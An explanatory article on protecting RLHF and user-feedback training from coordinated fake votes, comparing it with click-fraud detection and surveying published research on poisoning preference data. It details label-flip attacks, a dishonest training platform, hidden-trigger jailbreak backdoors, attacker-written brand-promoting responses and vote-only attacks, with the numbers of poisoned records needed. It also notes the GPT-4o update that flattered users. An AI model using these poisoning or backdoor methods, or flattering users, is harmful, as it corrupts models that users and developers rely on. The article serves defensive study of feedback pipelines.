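# Protecting AI feedback training from coordinated fake votes: what click-fraud detection shows

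## How human feedback trains a model, and how click fraud works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be better. The judgements come from paid annotators, from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and from visitors to public sites that show two anonymous models' answers and ask which is better. Anyone who can submit these judgements can also submit false ones, and enough false ones aimed at the same goal can change the model's answers. Online advertising has had a similar problem since the early 2000s. Advertising networks charge advertisers for each click on an ad, so advertisers can be charged for fake clicks. The networks have built systems to detect fake clicks and avoid billing for them.

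### Where human feedback enters training

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. After this stage it continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from this stage, completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

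That further training is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Then they use RLHF to train it on preferences, which mostly shapes style, tone and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. They also train it on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and no human vote is needed. AI systems now supply many of the preferences too, but Lambert expects larger pipelines to include human feedback eventually. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but share any bias the judging model has.

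### From one label to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for headphones under $100 and sees two responses. Response A compares three brands, response B recommends one, and the user picks A. The developer stores a feedback record containing the prompt, both responses, the choice, the time and the account. The choice is a preference label.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a model named InstructGPT, described the method that most later work starts from. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking yielded a label for every pair of responses, so four responses gave six labels and nine gave 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Since honest contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons,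 disagreement with the majority is weak evidence that a label is false.

The labels do not train the language model directly. They train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the probability that a person prefers A is

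P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives σ(1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label it computes a loss,

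loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and changes the model's parameters to reduce it. The user's vote for A has a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31. A vote for B would have had a loss of −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The push on the gap equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. Imagine that training could move the gap alone, with a step size of one: the vote for A would widen it from 1.00 to 1.27, and a vote for B would shrink it to 0.27. Labels that contradict the reward model push it harder than labels that agree with it.

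In a real reward model, one label among tens of thousands changes any score only slightly. But the model uses the same parameters to score every response, and it learns which features preferred responses tend to have. A vote against the single-brand answer therefore also slightly lowers the scores of similar answers, including answers to prompts nobody has voted on.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels for this step. The contractors' rankings affected the language model only through the reward model's scores, though the contractors had also written some of the answers it imitated at the earlier stage.

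A reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like the text it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty when the language model drifts from its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

r(response) − β ln(p(response) / p₀(response)),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the response, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

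A small β, which means a weak penalty, can turn a modest majority among voters into near certainty in the model's output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates a known result that the model that best satisfies this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, then with β = 1 the trained model favours A by 2.7 to 1, the same 73% as among the voters. With β = 0.1 it favours A by about 22,000 to 1, though a training run may stop well before that optimum.

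### Training without a separate reward model, and training on thumbs

Rafailov and colleagues also found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The result about the best model also works in reverse: from a trained model one can recover the reward for which that model would be optimal. It is β ln(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

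loss = −ln σ(β ln(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β ln(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))).

At the start, p equals p₀, so both terms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or generating responses along the way.

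*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports that DPO remains in wide use. For a simplified class of models, it shows that swapping the winner and the loser in one record shifts that record's contribution to the update by a fixed amount. The amount depends on β and on how different the two responses are, but not on how far training has progressed. The headphone example has the same property. The push was 0.27 in one direction and would have been 0.73 in the other if the winner and loser had been swapped, a change of 1, and the change would be 1 for any starting gap.

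Most products show users one response with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beneath it. Bradley-Terry and DPO need a pair of responses to compare, so they cannot use a single vote on its own. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for this kind of record. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The method compares the response's log-ratio, ln(p/p₀), with a reference value, which estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. A thumbs-up pushes the log-ratio above the reference value, and a thumbs-down pushes it below.

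In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. With one 7-billion-parameter model, they could discard 90% of the positive examples and KTO still did better than DPO. KTO's loss also flattens at both ends, so a record that conflicts strongly with the current model has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against mislabelled data but can also make training ignore correct records that are merely hard to learn from.

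At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a different route in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the "Love" reactions that users can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. They assembled a million examples, raised the share with a Love to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive one. They combined its score with helpfulness and safety scores from reward models trained on annotators' labels. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than the version with none. Models optimized heavily for Love also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The researchers call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they left the adversarial examples in and relied on the safety score to limit the harm.

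Meta's experiment is good evidence that a large developer can turn casual reactions from the public into training data, but it does not show how common the practice is. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that some developers use votes from ordinary users only to evaluate models.

### Pay-per-click advertising

An advertiser can pay for an online ad each time a site shows it, each time somebody clicks on it, or each time a click leads to a purchase or some other useful action. Google switched its AdWords programme to payment per click in February 2002, and the model soon brought in much of the company's revenue. Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* describes how payment per click worked in 2006, when he examined Google's defences against invalid clicks as part of the settlement of a lawsuit over them.

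His example is an accounting firm that wants its ad to appear when somebody searches for "tax return". The firm offers up to $10 a click and sets a budget of $100 a day. Google ranks the competing ads by the price offered multiplied by a quality score, which depends largely on how often people click on the ad. Each click takes money out of the day's budget. At the full price ten clicks empty it, and the ad disappears until the next day. (In practice the price is usually below the maximum, and Google spreads the ad's appearances over the day.)

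A rival accounting firm can therefore benefit from ten fake clicks. They cost the first firm $100 and remove its ad from the auction. The rival's ad moves up the page, and the rival may also pay less for each click because there is one fewer bidder.

Website owners have a different reason to cheat. Under AdSense, which Google launched in March 2003, a publisher (anyone from a newspaper to a blogger) puts Google's ads on its own pages. The advertiser pays for each click, and Google passes part of the money to the publisher. A publisher who clicks on the ads on his own site, or gets others to, is paying himself out of the advertisers' budgets. Tuzhilin considered this the more serious problem for Google. A much larger percentage of invalid clicks came from dishonest publishers than from dishonest advertisers, though he could not tell whether the same was true of absolute numbers. Small self-service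 publishers caused most of the problem.

The clicks can come from software, low-paid workers or a technical fault, according to NYU Stern's synopsis of the report. Google prefers the term "invalid click" to "fraudulent click". An invalid click is any click the network decides not to charge for, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

### Fake clicks and fake labels side by side

A business rival has almost the same motive to corrupt model training as to commit click fraud. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that submits false labels so that a system recommends its products more often, or a competitor's less often. Other attackers might want to suppress information, for instance about vaccines, or to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An attacker could open fake accounts, take over real ones, sign up as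 an annotator or bribe existing annotators.

Feedback training has no close counterpart to the dishonest publisher, because a user earns nothing for a thumbs-up and a paid annotator can normally expect the same fee whichever response they pick.

| | Fake click | Fake preference label |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A click on an ad | A vote for one of two responses, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one |
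| Who submits it | A publisher, a rival advertiser, or people and software working for them | A user, a visitor to a comparison site, a paid annotator, or software posing as one of them |
| Who is harmed | The advertiser who pays for the click | The model's users, its developer, and any company or subject that the changed answers treat unfairly |
| What the faker gains | A share of the click's price, or a rival's ad off the page | Answers that favour the faker's product, opinion or other goal |
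| How soon the faker sees the result | Within hours or days | After the next training run and release |
| Can the harm be refunded? | Yes: the network cancels the charge or credits the advertiser | No: there is no charge to cancel, and users have already read the answers |

The wait for a result varies a lot between developers. At Meta, a round of reinforcement learning took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 processors, plus the time to collect the reactions, train the reward model and test the outcome. Labels from paid annotators can take longer to have any effect. Lambert describes a typical contract in which labels arrive weekly for six weeks and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth.

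## Finding out which feedback outsiders can reach

The first step in defending a feedback pipeline is to list every place where an outsider can create or alter a feedback record, and what they control there. Someone who clicks on an ad controls very little, because the advertiser wrote the ad and the network chose to show it. A chatbot user controls more, because they write the prompt and can influence the response through it.

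### What an outsider controls at each entry point

Suppose a headphone seller wants a chatbot to recommend its brand. The seller can press thumbs-up only on the chatbot's answers, which may never mention the brand. But the seller can ask the chatbot to repeat a paragraph praising the brand, then press thumbs-up. The developer stores this as a response that the model generated and a user liked, although the seller wrote the text. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting votes only on prompts it chooses.

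| Entry point | Prompt | Response text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot | Outsider writes it | Outsider can steer it through the prompt | Outsider chooses it |
| Side-by-side vote, in a chatbot or on a comparison site | Outsider writes it | Outsider can steer it, but must pick one of the two responses | Outsider chooses it |
| Follow-up message that implies approval or complaint | Outsider writes it | Outsider can steer it through the prompt | Developer infers it from the outsider's wording |
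| Accepting a code suggestion | Outsider writes the surrounding code | Outsider can steer it, and can edit it after accepting | Developer infers it from what the outsider does |
| Contract annotation | Developer usually supplies it | Usually the model's own; some contractors also write answers | Annotator chooses it |
| Public preference dataset | Publisher controls it | Publisher controls it | Publisher controls it |
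| Outside training platform | Platform can alter it | Platform can alter it | Platform can alter it |

Feedback in follow-up messages is far more common than votes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled each user message after the first in 109 public conversations as feedback or not. They counted praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. By comparison, about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot get a Love reaction.

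Software has to find this feedback. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for this, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. An attacker can write praise that no classifier would miss. If fakes are 1% of all feedback, and the classifier catches every fake but only 36% of the honest feedback, fakes make up 2.7% of the feedback it collects, not counting messages flagged by mistake.

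The conversations came from two collections that other developers can download. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from visitors to the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of the prompts that led to praise came from users who were trying to talk a model into harmful tasks and praised it to encourage it. These users probably weren't thinking about training, but a developer who downloads the collection and rewards whatever users praised would still teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

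Whoever runs the training software has the most control. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a laboratory demonstration of a dishonest training platform. The customer supplies preference labels meant to make a model less hateful. The platform uses a small classifier to pick out records about hate speech and swaps the winner and the loser in some or all of them. It then trains the customer's model on the altered labels in the usual way.

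The attack lowered overall accuracy only slightly, so the customer had little warning from that measure. When Entezami and Naseh left the labels intact, a reward model built on GPT-2, a small, old language model, matched 66.7% of preferences. Reversing half of the targeted labels lowered that to 66.0%, and reversing all of them lowered it to 63.4%. The researchers report that the attack steered language models towards the behaviour the customer wanted to remove.

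Checks on accounts cannot stop this attack because it requires no fake accounts. An attacker could also tamper with free training software instead of relying on a rented service. Developers had downloaded TRL, a popular RLHF library, more than 8 million times when Entezami and Naseh wrote.

### Coding assistants retrain within hours

The fastest feedback loops that developers have described are in programming tools. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

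To explain the method, Jackson and colleagues give a simplified reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore encourages suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time and discourages the others.

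If honest programmers see a suggestion to install a certain package 1,500 times a day and accept it 300 times, the acceptance rate is 20%. Training discourages the suggestion because the rate is below 25%. If an attacker's accounts then bring up the same suggestion 100 times and accept it every time, the rate rises to 400 out of 1,600, or exactly 25%. With a few more fake acceptances, training would start to encourage the suggestion. A hundred acceptances are a tiny part of 400 million requests, but the attacker has to outweigh only the honest feedback on this one suggestion. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and the model also learns from similar suggestions, so the number of fakes needed could be quite different.

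Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards. Cursor hasn't published the full reward formula, but part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes. In live tests, Cursor also measured how often those edits stayed in the user's code and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

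Before each release, Cursor runs automated tests to make sure the new version is not significantly worse. A campaign that changed only which package the model recommends could have no effect on those test scores. The short cycle also lets an attacker try a method in the morning and see by the evening whether it worked, as click fraudsters have always been able to do.

Other coding tools use similar signals, though their makers don't describe such fast updates. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out. The data can include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and the suggestions that users accepted or modified. A modified suggestion contains the user's own text, so if GitHub trains the model to imitate it, an outsider controls the response the model learns from as well as its label.

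GitHub also trains dozens of candidate models a month for one Copilot feature. It tries the most promising ones on a small share of real requests and tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. Fake behaviour during such a trial could influence which candidate GitHub releases, even if none of it entered the training data. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, gives less detail but writes that feedback from production directly drives its training runs.

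### What chatbot developers disclose

OpenAI confirmed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Before a release, the company also compared candidate models on thumbs votes and side-by-side preferences from a small group of users, so votes could affect both the training and the decision to release.

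More recent documents confirm that the route is still open but give less detail. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs vote allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company trained the model on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, but not on interactions with the model itself. The training data ended no later than 6 August 2026 and the model went on sale in the EU on 3 September, so anything a user submitted took at least four weeks to reach the public in that model.

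Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has the same kind of button. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 to allow training on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and that the company can still process feedback from users who opt out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that when a user votes thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

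Google's *Feedback* lists the kinds of feedback Google collects in AI Studio, its site for developers trying out its models: thumbs votes, written comments, and votes between two responses or two generated apps. Google stores the user's prompts and uploaded files with this feedback, which it uses to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google also names chats with its Gemini apps as a source of user data for Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download.

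xAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that it trains on users' interactions with the model and on data from contractors. It also reports refining the model continuously on new data, but doesn't say how often or whether that data includes votes.

Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback, and according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, Google disconnects reviewed feedback on its Gemini Notebook product from the user's account. This is good for privacy, but a developer can find one person voting from 50 accounts only while it still knows which account cast each vote. It has to run that check before removing the link, or keep a code that distinguishes accounts without naming anyone.

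It also matters which users' data is left out of training. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers by default, GitHub excludes its business plans, and Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on the data of customers who switch on Privacy Mode. An attacker will leave training switched on, so every honest user who opts out increases the attacker's share of the remaining data. For example, 100 fake records among 10,000 honest ones are about 1% of the total, but about 2% if half of the honest records are removed.

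Outsiders cannot learn much more than this about most models. The EU requires developers to disclose in a public summary whether they trained on user interactions (European Commission, *General FAQ*), but a "Yes" doesn't reveal whether they used votes, follow-ups or just the text of chats. By August 2026, the research group AI Accountability Lab had found 39 of these summaries, only one of them from a Chinese developer, and believed about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

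### Annotator fraud and the evidence of real attacks

Paid annotators have committed fraud, mostly for money. In 2025 *Inc.* magazine reported, based on internal documents, that Scale AI, which supplies annotators to AI developers, had struggled with spam from contractors on a project for Google. Contractors had submitted gibberish, false information and AI-generated text, and some had been paid for it. Journalists have also found annotators' accounts for sale online.

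A contractor who clicks at random to finish sooner adds noise to the labels but doesn't push the model in any chosen direction. The trade in accounts is more worrying, because a buyer could cast coordinated votes from accounts that have already passed the screening tests.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed language model through its preference feedback. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. Votes had probably contributed to the flattery, but the company did not attribute it to an attack. In 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its launch, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. The users did this through conversation rather than votes, often by telling Tay to repeat their words.

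The best real precedent is Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that there had been at least four large attempts to mislead the filter within a few months. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let them through. People will therefore organise false feedback when a model prevents them from making money. The lack of confirmed cases for chatbots is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a developer would have to notice a small change in a few answers, trace it to the votes and publish the finding.

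### Who would gain

Sellers seem the most likely attackers. A seller needs to change only a few answers on one subject, can do it with ordinary user accounts, and can see the result in its sales. A rival AI developer might want to make the whole chatbot worse, but would need far more votes to affect answers on many subjects.

A government that wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim has a harder task than a seller if the model rarely makes the claim unprompted. The government can use prompts that produce the claim, or take slower routes, such as placing people among the annotators or publishing a useful dataset with a few hundred altered records. Vandals want a result that people will notice and share. They may not care which offensive answer they get, so they can try many and continue with whatever works.

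### A worked example

Fern is an imaginary chatbot that answers general questions and gives shopping advice. Its developer retrains it once a month on that month's feedback and one public dataset, using a rented training service. The list of entry points might look like this:

| Entry point | Records | Who can reach it | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs votes | 60,000 a month | Anyone with a free account | Prompt and label; response through the prompt |
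| Side-by-side votes | 20,000 a month | Anyone with a free account, when Fern offers a pair | Prompt, and the choice between two responses |
| Approval inferred from follow-ups | 300,000 a month | Anyone with a free account | Prompt and wording of the follow-up |
| Contract labels | 10,000 a month | 50 contractors, and anyone who buys an account from one | Only the choice between two responses |
| Public preference dataset | 40,000, downloaded once | Whoever published it | Everything in it |
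| Trial of next month's candidates | 5,000 votes a month | Users whom the developer places in the trial | Part of the decision on which candidate to release |
| Rented training service | All training records | The service's staff, or somebody who breaks in | Everything |

Suppose the headphone seller opens 30 free accounts and casts one thumbs vote from each. Those votes are 0.05% of the month's thumbs votes, but if only 300 honest votes concern headphones, they are 9% of the votes on that subject.

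Buying a contractor's account would help the seller much less. Each contractor labels about 200 comparisons a month and cannot choose the prompts. If 20 of the 10,000 comparisons concern headphones, a bought account would receive one of them every two or three months.

For this threat, the developer should start with the thumbs votes and the follow-ups, where the seller can choose the subject and influence the answer. It could immediately stop training on responses that only repeat text from the prompt, and start counting votes by subject as well as in total. The dataset and the training service need different checks, because anyone who controls them can alter hundreds of headphone records without opening an account.

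## How much fake feedback changes a model

The effect of each fake label on a model varies, whereas an advertiser paying $10 per click loses $10 to each fake one. In one experiment, about 90 reversed labels moved a response from the bottom of a reward model's ranking to the top. In another, 5,000 false votes in a dataset of 10,000 made a model repeat false claims in only 16% of its answers. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker controlled and how the researchers measured success.

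### Reversing existing labels

The simplest attack is to pick some records in a dataset and swap the winner and the loser, leaving the text unchanged. Bribed annotators or somebody with access to the stored data could do this.

Wu and colleagues tested a fake-feedback attack in which the attacker chooses one target response and tries to make the reward model score it above the others. They built the reward model from LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, and trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public dataset of about 30,000 records in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers.

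The attacker reverses labels on comparisons in which the losing response resembles the target, either in its text or in the score an honestly trained reward model gives it. Both ways of choosing comparisons worked about equally well. Reversing the labels marks these losing responses as winners, which raises their scores and the target's.

The researchers made the task hard by targeting the response that a reward model trained without fake labels scored lowest. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90, made the target score at least as high as every response they compared it with. The opposite attack, pushing the best response to the bottom, also succeeded completely at 0.3%. The model's accuracy on other comparisons hardly changed, and the three defences they tried made little difference.

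They then used poisoned reward models to train a language model. Without an attack, the trained model chose a randomly selected target response less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels reversed (about 300), it chose the target 93% of the time. The rate rose to 93.5% with 3% reversed and 99% with 5%, so the first 300 reversed labels caused most of the change and the next 1,200 added only about six percentage points.

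The dataset made this attack easier than usual because it contains a limited set of prompts and responses, and the same response appears in many comparisons. The attacker could therefore reverse many labels on copies or near-copies of the target.

A formula helps to explain why copies matter so much. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, treat each reversed label as a push on the model's parameters, with a strength and a direction. Suppose the attacker reverses K labels, each push has a strength of at most B, and the similarity between any two directions is at most μ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The combined push is then at most

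B √(K + μK(K − 1)).

For 100 reversed labels, the formula gives a total push of 10B if the directions are unrelated and 100B if they are identical. The total is smaller for unrelated directions because the pushes move the model in 100 different ways instead of adding up in one direction. The formula comes from a simplified version of DPO, but pushes add up the same way in a reward model.

Wu and colleagues also attacked reward models in other fields, where they had to reverse a larger share of the labels. For a model trained on 4,500 comparisons of Amazon product reviews, reversing 1% of the labels (45) made the attack succeed 60 to 70% of the time, and reversing 5% made it succeed every time. For two of three simulated robots, reversing 10% raised the success rate to only just over 50%. These figures are averages over five runs, but they ran the language-model experiment only once because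 of its cost, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.3% result was luck.

The attacker also needs a way to reverse those 90 labels. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators supplied the larger dataset behind their experiment, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it, about 20 times the 0.3% the attack needed. But annotators can only falsify comparisons they receive. If the target has 100 near-copies scattered at random, the four annotators would see about six of them. The 0.3% figure applies to an attacker who can search the whole dataset and change any label. For the simulated robots and video games, however, the attack weakened only slowly when the attacker could see less of the data.

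A broader goal seems to take many more labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer in general, which would raise costs because many companies charge by length. They also used LLaMA-7B, with about 330,000 records from the same data project, and reversed 5% of the labels, about 16,500.

The attack started from the comparisons in which the shorter answer had won. It kept those where an honest reward model scored the two answers similarly, so that reversing them would do little damage to the model's safety. Then it reversed the ones with the largest difference in length. After training, the model gave a longer answer than an honestly trained model on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

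The researchers compared this with reversing the same number of labels, chosen at random from comparisons that the shorter answer had won. Answers were then longer on only 57% of prompts, and 13.7% of answers were harmful. Carefully selecting which labels to reverse had produced a stronger effect with less visible damage.

### Hidden triggers

Some attackers want a model to behave badly for them but normally for everyone else. They can pair the bad behaviour with a trigger, a word or phrase that had no special effect before training. Anyone who knows the trigger can then type it to switch the behaviour on.

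*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who both writes prompts and chooses the winning answers. The annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and always votes for the more harmful answer. The experiments used a public Anthropic dataset with about 42,500 comparisons on harmlessness and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

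The smaller reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained without poisoned records, it scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test comparisons. With 212 poisoned records in the data (0.5%), it did just as well on ordinary prompts, but it scored the safer answer higher only 42.5% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, that figure fell to 28%.

Changing the language model was much harder. It gave harmful answers to the trigger only when the poisoning rate reached about 5%, or some 2,100 records. The attacker cannot vote during reinforcement learning, so the language model has to write a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it. With few poisoned prompts, this probably happens too rarely to matter. An attack limited to one topic, murder, worked at 3%. Both sizes of model became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

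A trigger can also be an ordinary word, which is harder to search for than an odd secret one. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed labels only on questions that began with "How". Their model gave longer answers than a model trained on unaltered labels on 70% of those questions and 54% of others.

DPO doesn't have the separate reinforcement-learning step that protected the language model here. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the trigger attack with DPO on the same Anthropic data, using three 7-billion-parameter models. They found that 0.5% of the records could be enough, compared with at least 4% for reinforcement learning.

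The 0.5% figure depends on which records the attacker poisons. The researchers first trained an honest model with DPO, then picked the records where it ranked the winner furthest above the loser. Once reversed, these labels contradict the model most strongly, so they push it hardest. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, after five passes through the data:

| Poisoned records | How the attacker chose them | Harmfulness rating |
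|---|---|---|
| 212 (0.5%) | At random | 2.26 |
| 212 (0.5%) | With the honest model's help | 3.42 |
| About 1,700 (4%) | At random | 3.43 |
| About 1,700 (4%) | With the honest model's help | 4.24 |

By this measure, 212 well-chosen records had as much effect as 1,700 random ones. But to choose them, an attacker needs access to something close to the developer's own model. The best 0.5% of records for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have that access, so the results for random records better indicate what they could do.

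Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need to poison 25% of the data, even with well-chosen records, to make a model more harmful in general. They also found that attacks grew stronger with more passes through the data and with a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Responses that the attacker writes

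Anyone who publishes a preference dataset can also write the responses in it. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants a model to mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or Shell, in a positive or negative tone. The headphone seller wants something similar.

The researchers added poisoned records to two public datasets. They added 2,000 to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, equal to 4.6% of the original 44,000, and 3,500 to a set of 349,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes, equal to 1%. They used another language model, PaLM 2, to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target name in the intended tone but otherwise changed little. Most of the added records showed one of these rewritten answers beating an ordinary bad answer. In the rest, which were meant to teach the tone, the losing answer mentioned the name in the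 wrong tone.

The language model under attack was FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate winning answers, including the attacker's. Then it wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a poisoned reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the picked answers. The researchers repeated this three times.

The 24 attacks covered every combination of six names, two tones and two datasets. An attack counted as successful if the share of answers the attacker wanted kept rising and reached at least 10%. Eighteen succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks with a positive tone, at least 95% of the final answers praised the name. Negative attacks were harder, and in five of them the final share of wanted answers was about 3% or less.

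A 95% success rate would be a poor result for a real advertiser, because testers would quickly reject a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in answers about tax returns. The researchers did not try to limit the praise to relevant questions, so the experiment does not show how well a less obvious version would work.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that success depended on how often the language model mentioned the name before training with the reward model began. Every attack succeeded if the imitation stage had raised mentions above 5.3% of answers. A poisoned reward model can favour only answers that the language model writes. They conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the name was already fairly common in the language model's answers.

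### Votes alone

Most outsiders can only type prompts and vote on answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what such a user can do. The attacker writes a prompt that contains a true statement and a false one and gets the model to repeat one of them at random, then votes for the false one. The choice needs to be fairly even, because a vote for an answer the model was certain to give changes the model little.

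An attacker can easily get a model to produce the false text. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of 150 attempts, close to the ideal of half. The researchers could not retrain GPT-5 on votes, so they used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They mixed the attacker's votes with records from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose public dataset that stood in for honest users. For most of the training they used KTO, the method for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

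| What the researchers tested | Training method | Poisoned records | Share of poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, multiple choice | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 65% (5% before the attack) |
| False financial news, multiple choice | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before the attack) |
| False financial news, multiple choice | KTO | 100 added to 10,000 honest ones | 73% (34% before the attack) |
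| Insecure code, open-ended | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented animals and false news, open-ended | KTO | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | The model went back to its old answers |
| Invented facts, open-ended, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented animals, multiple choice | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
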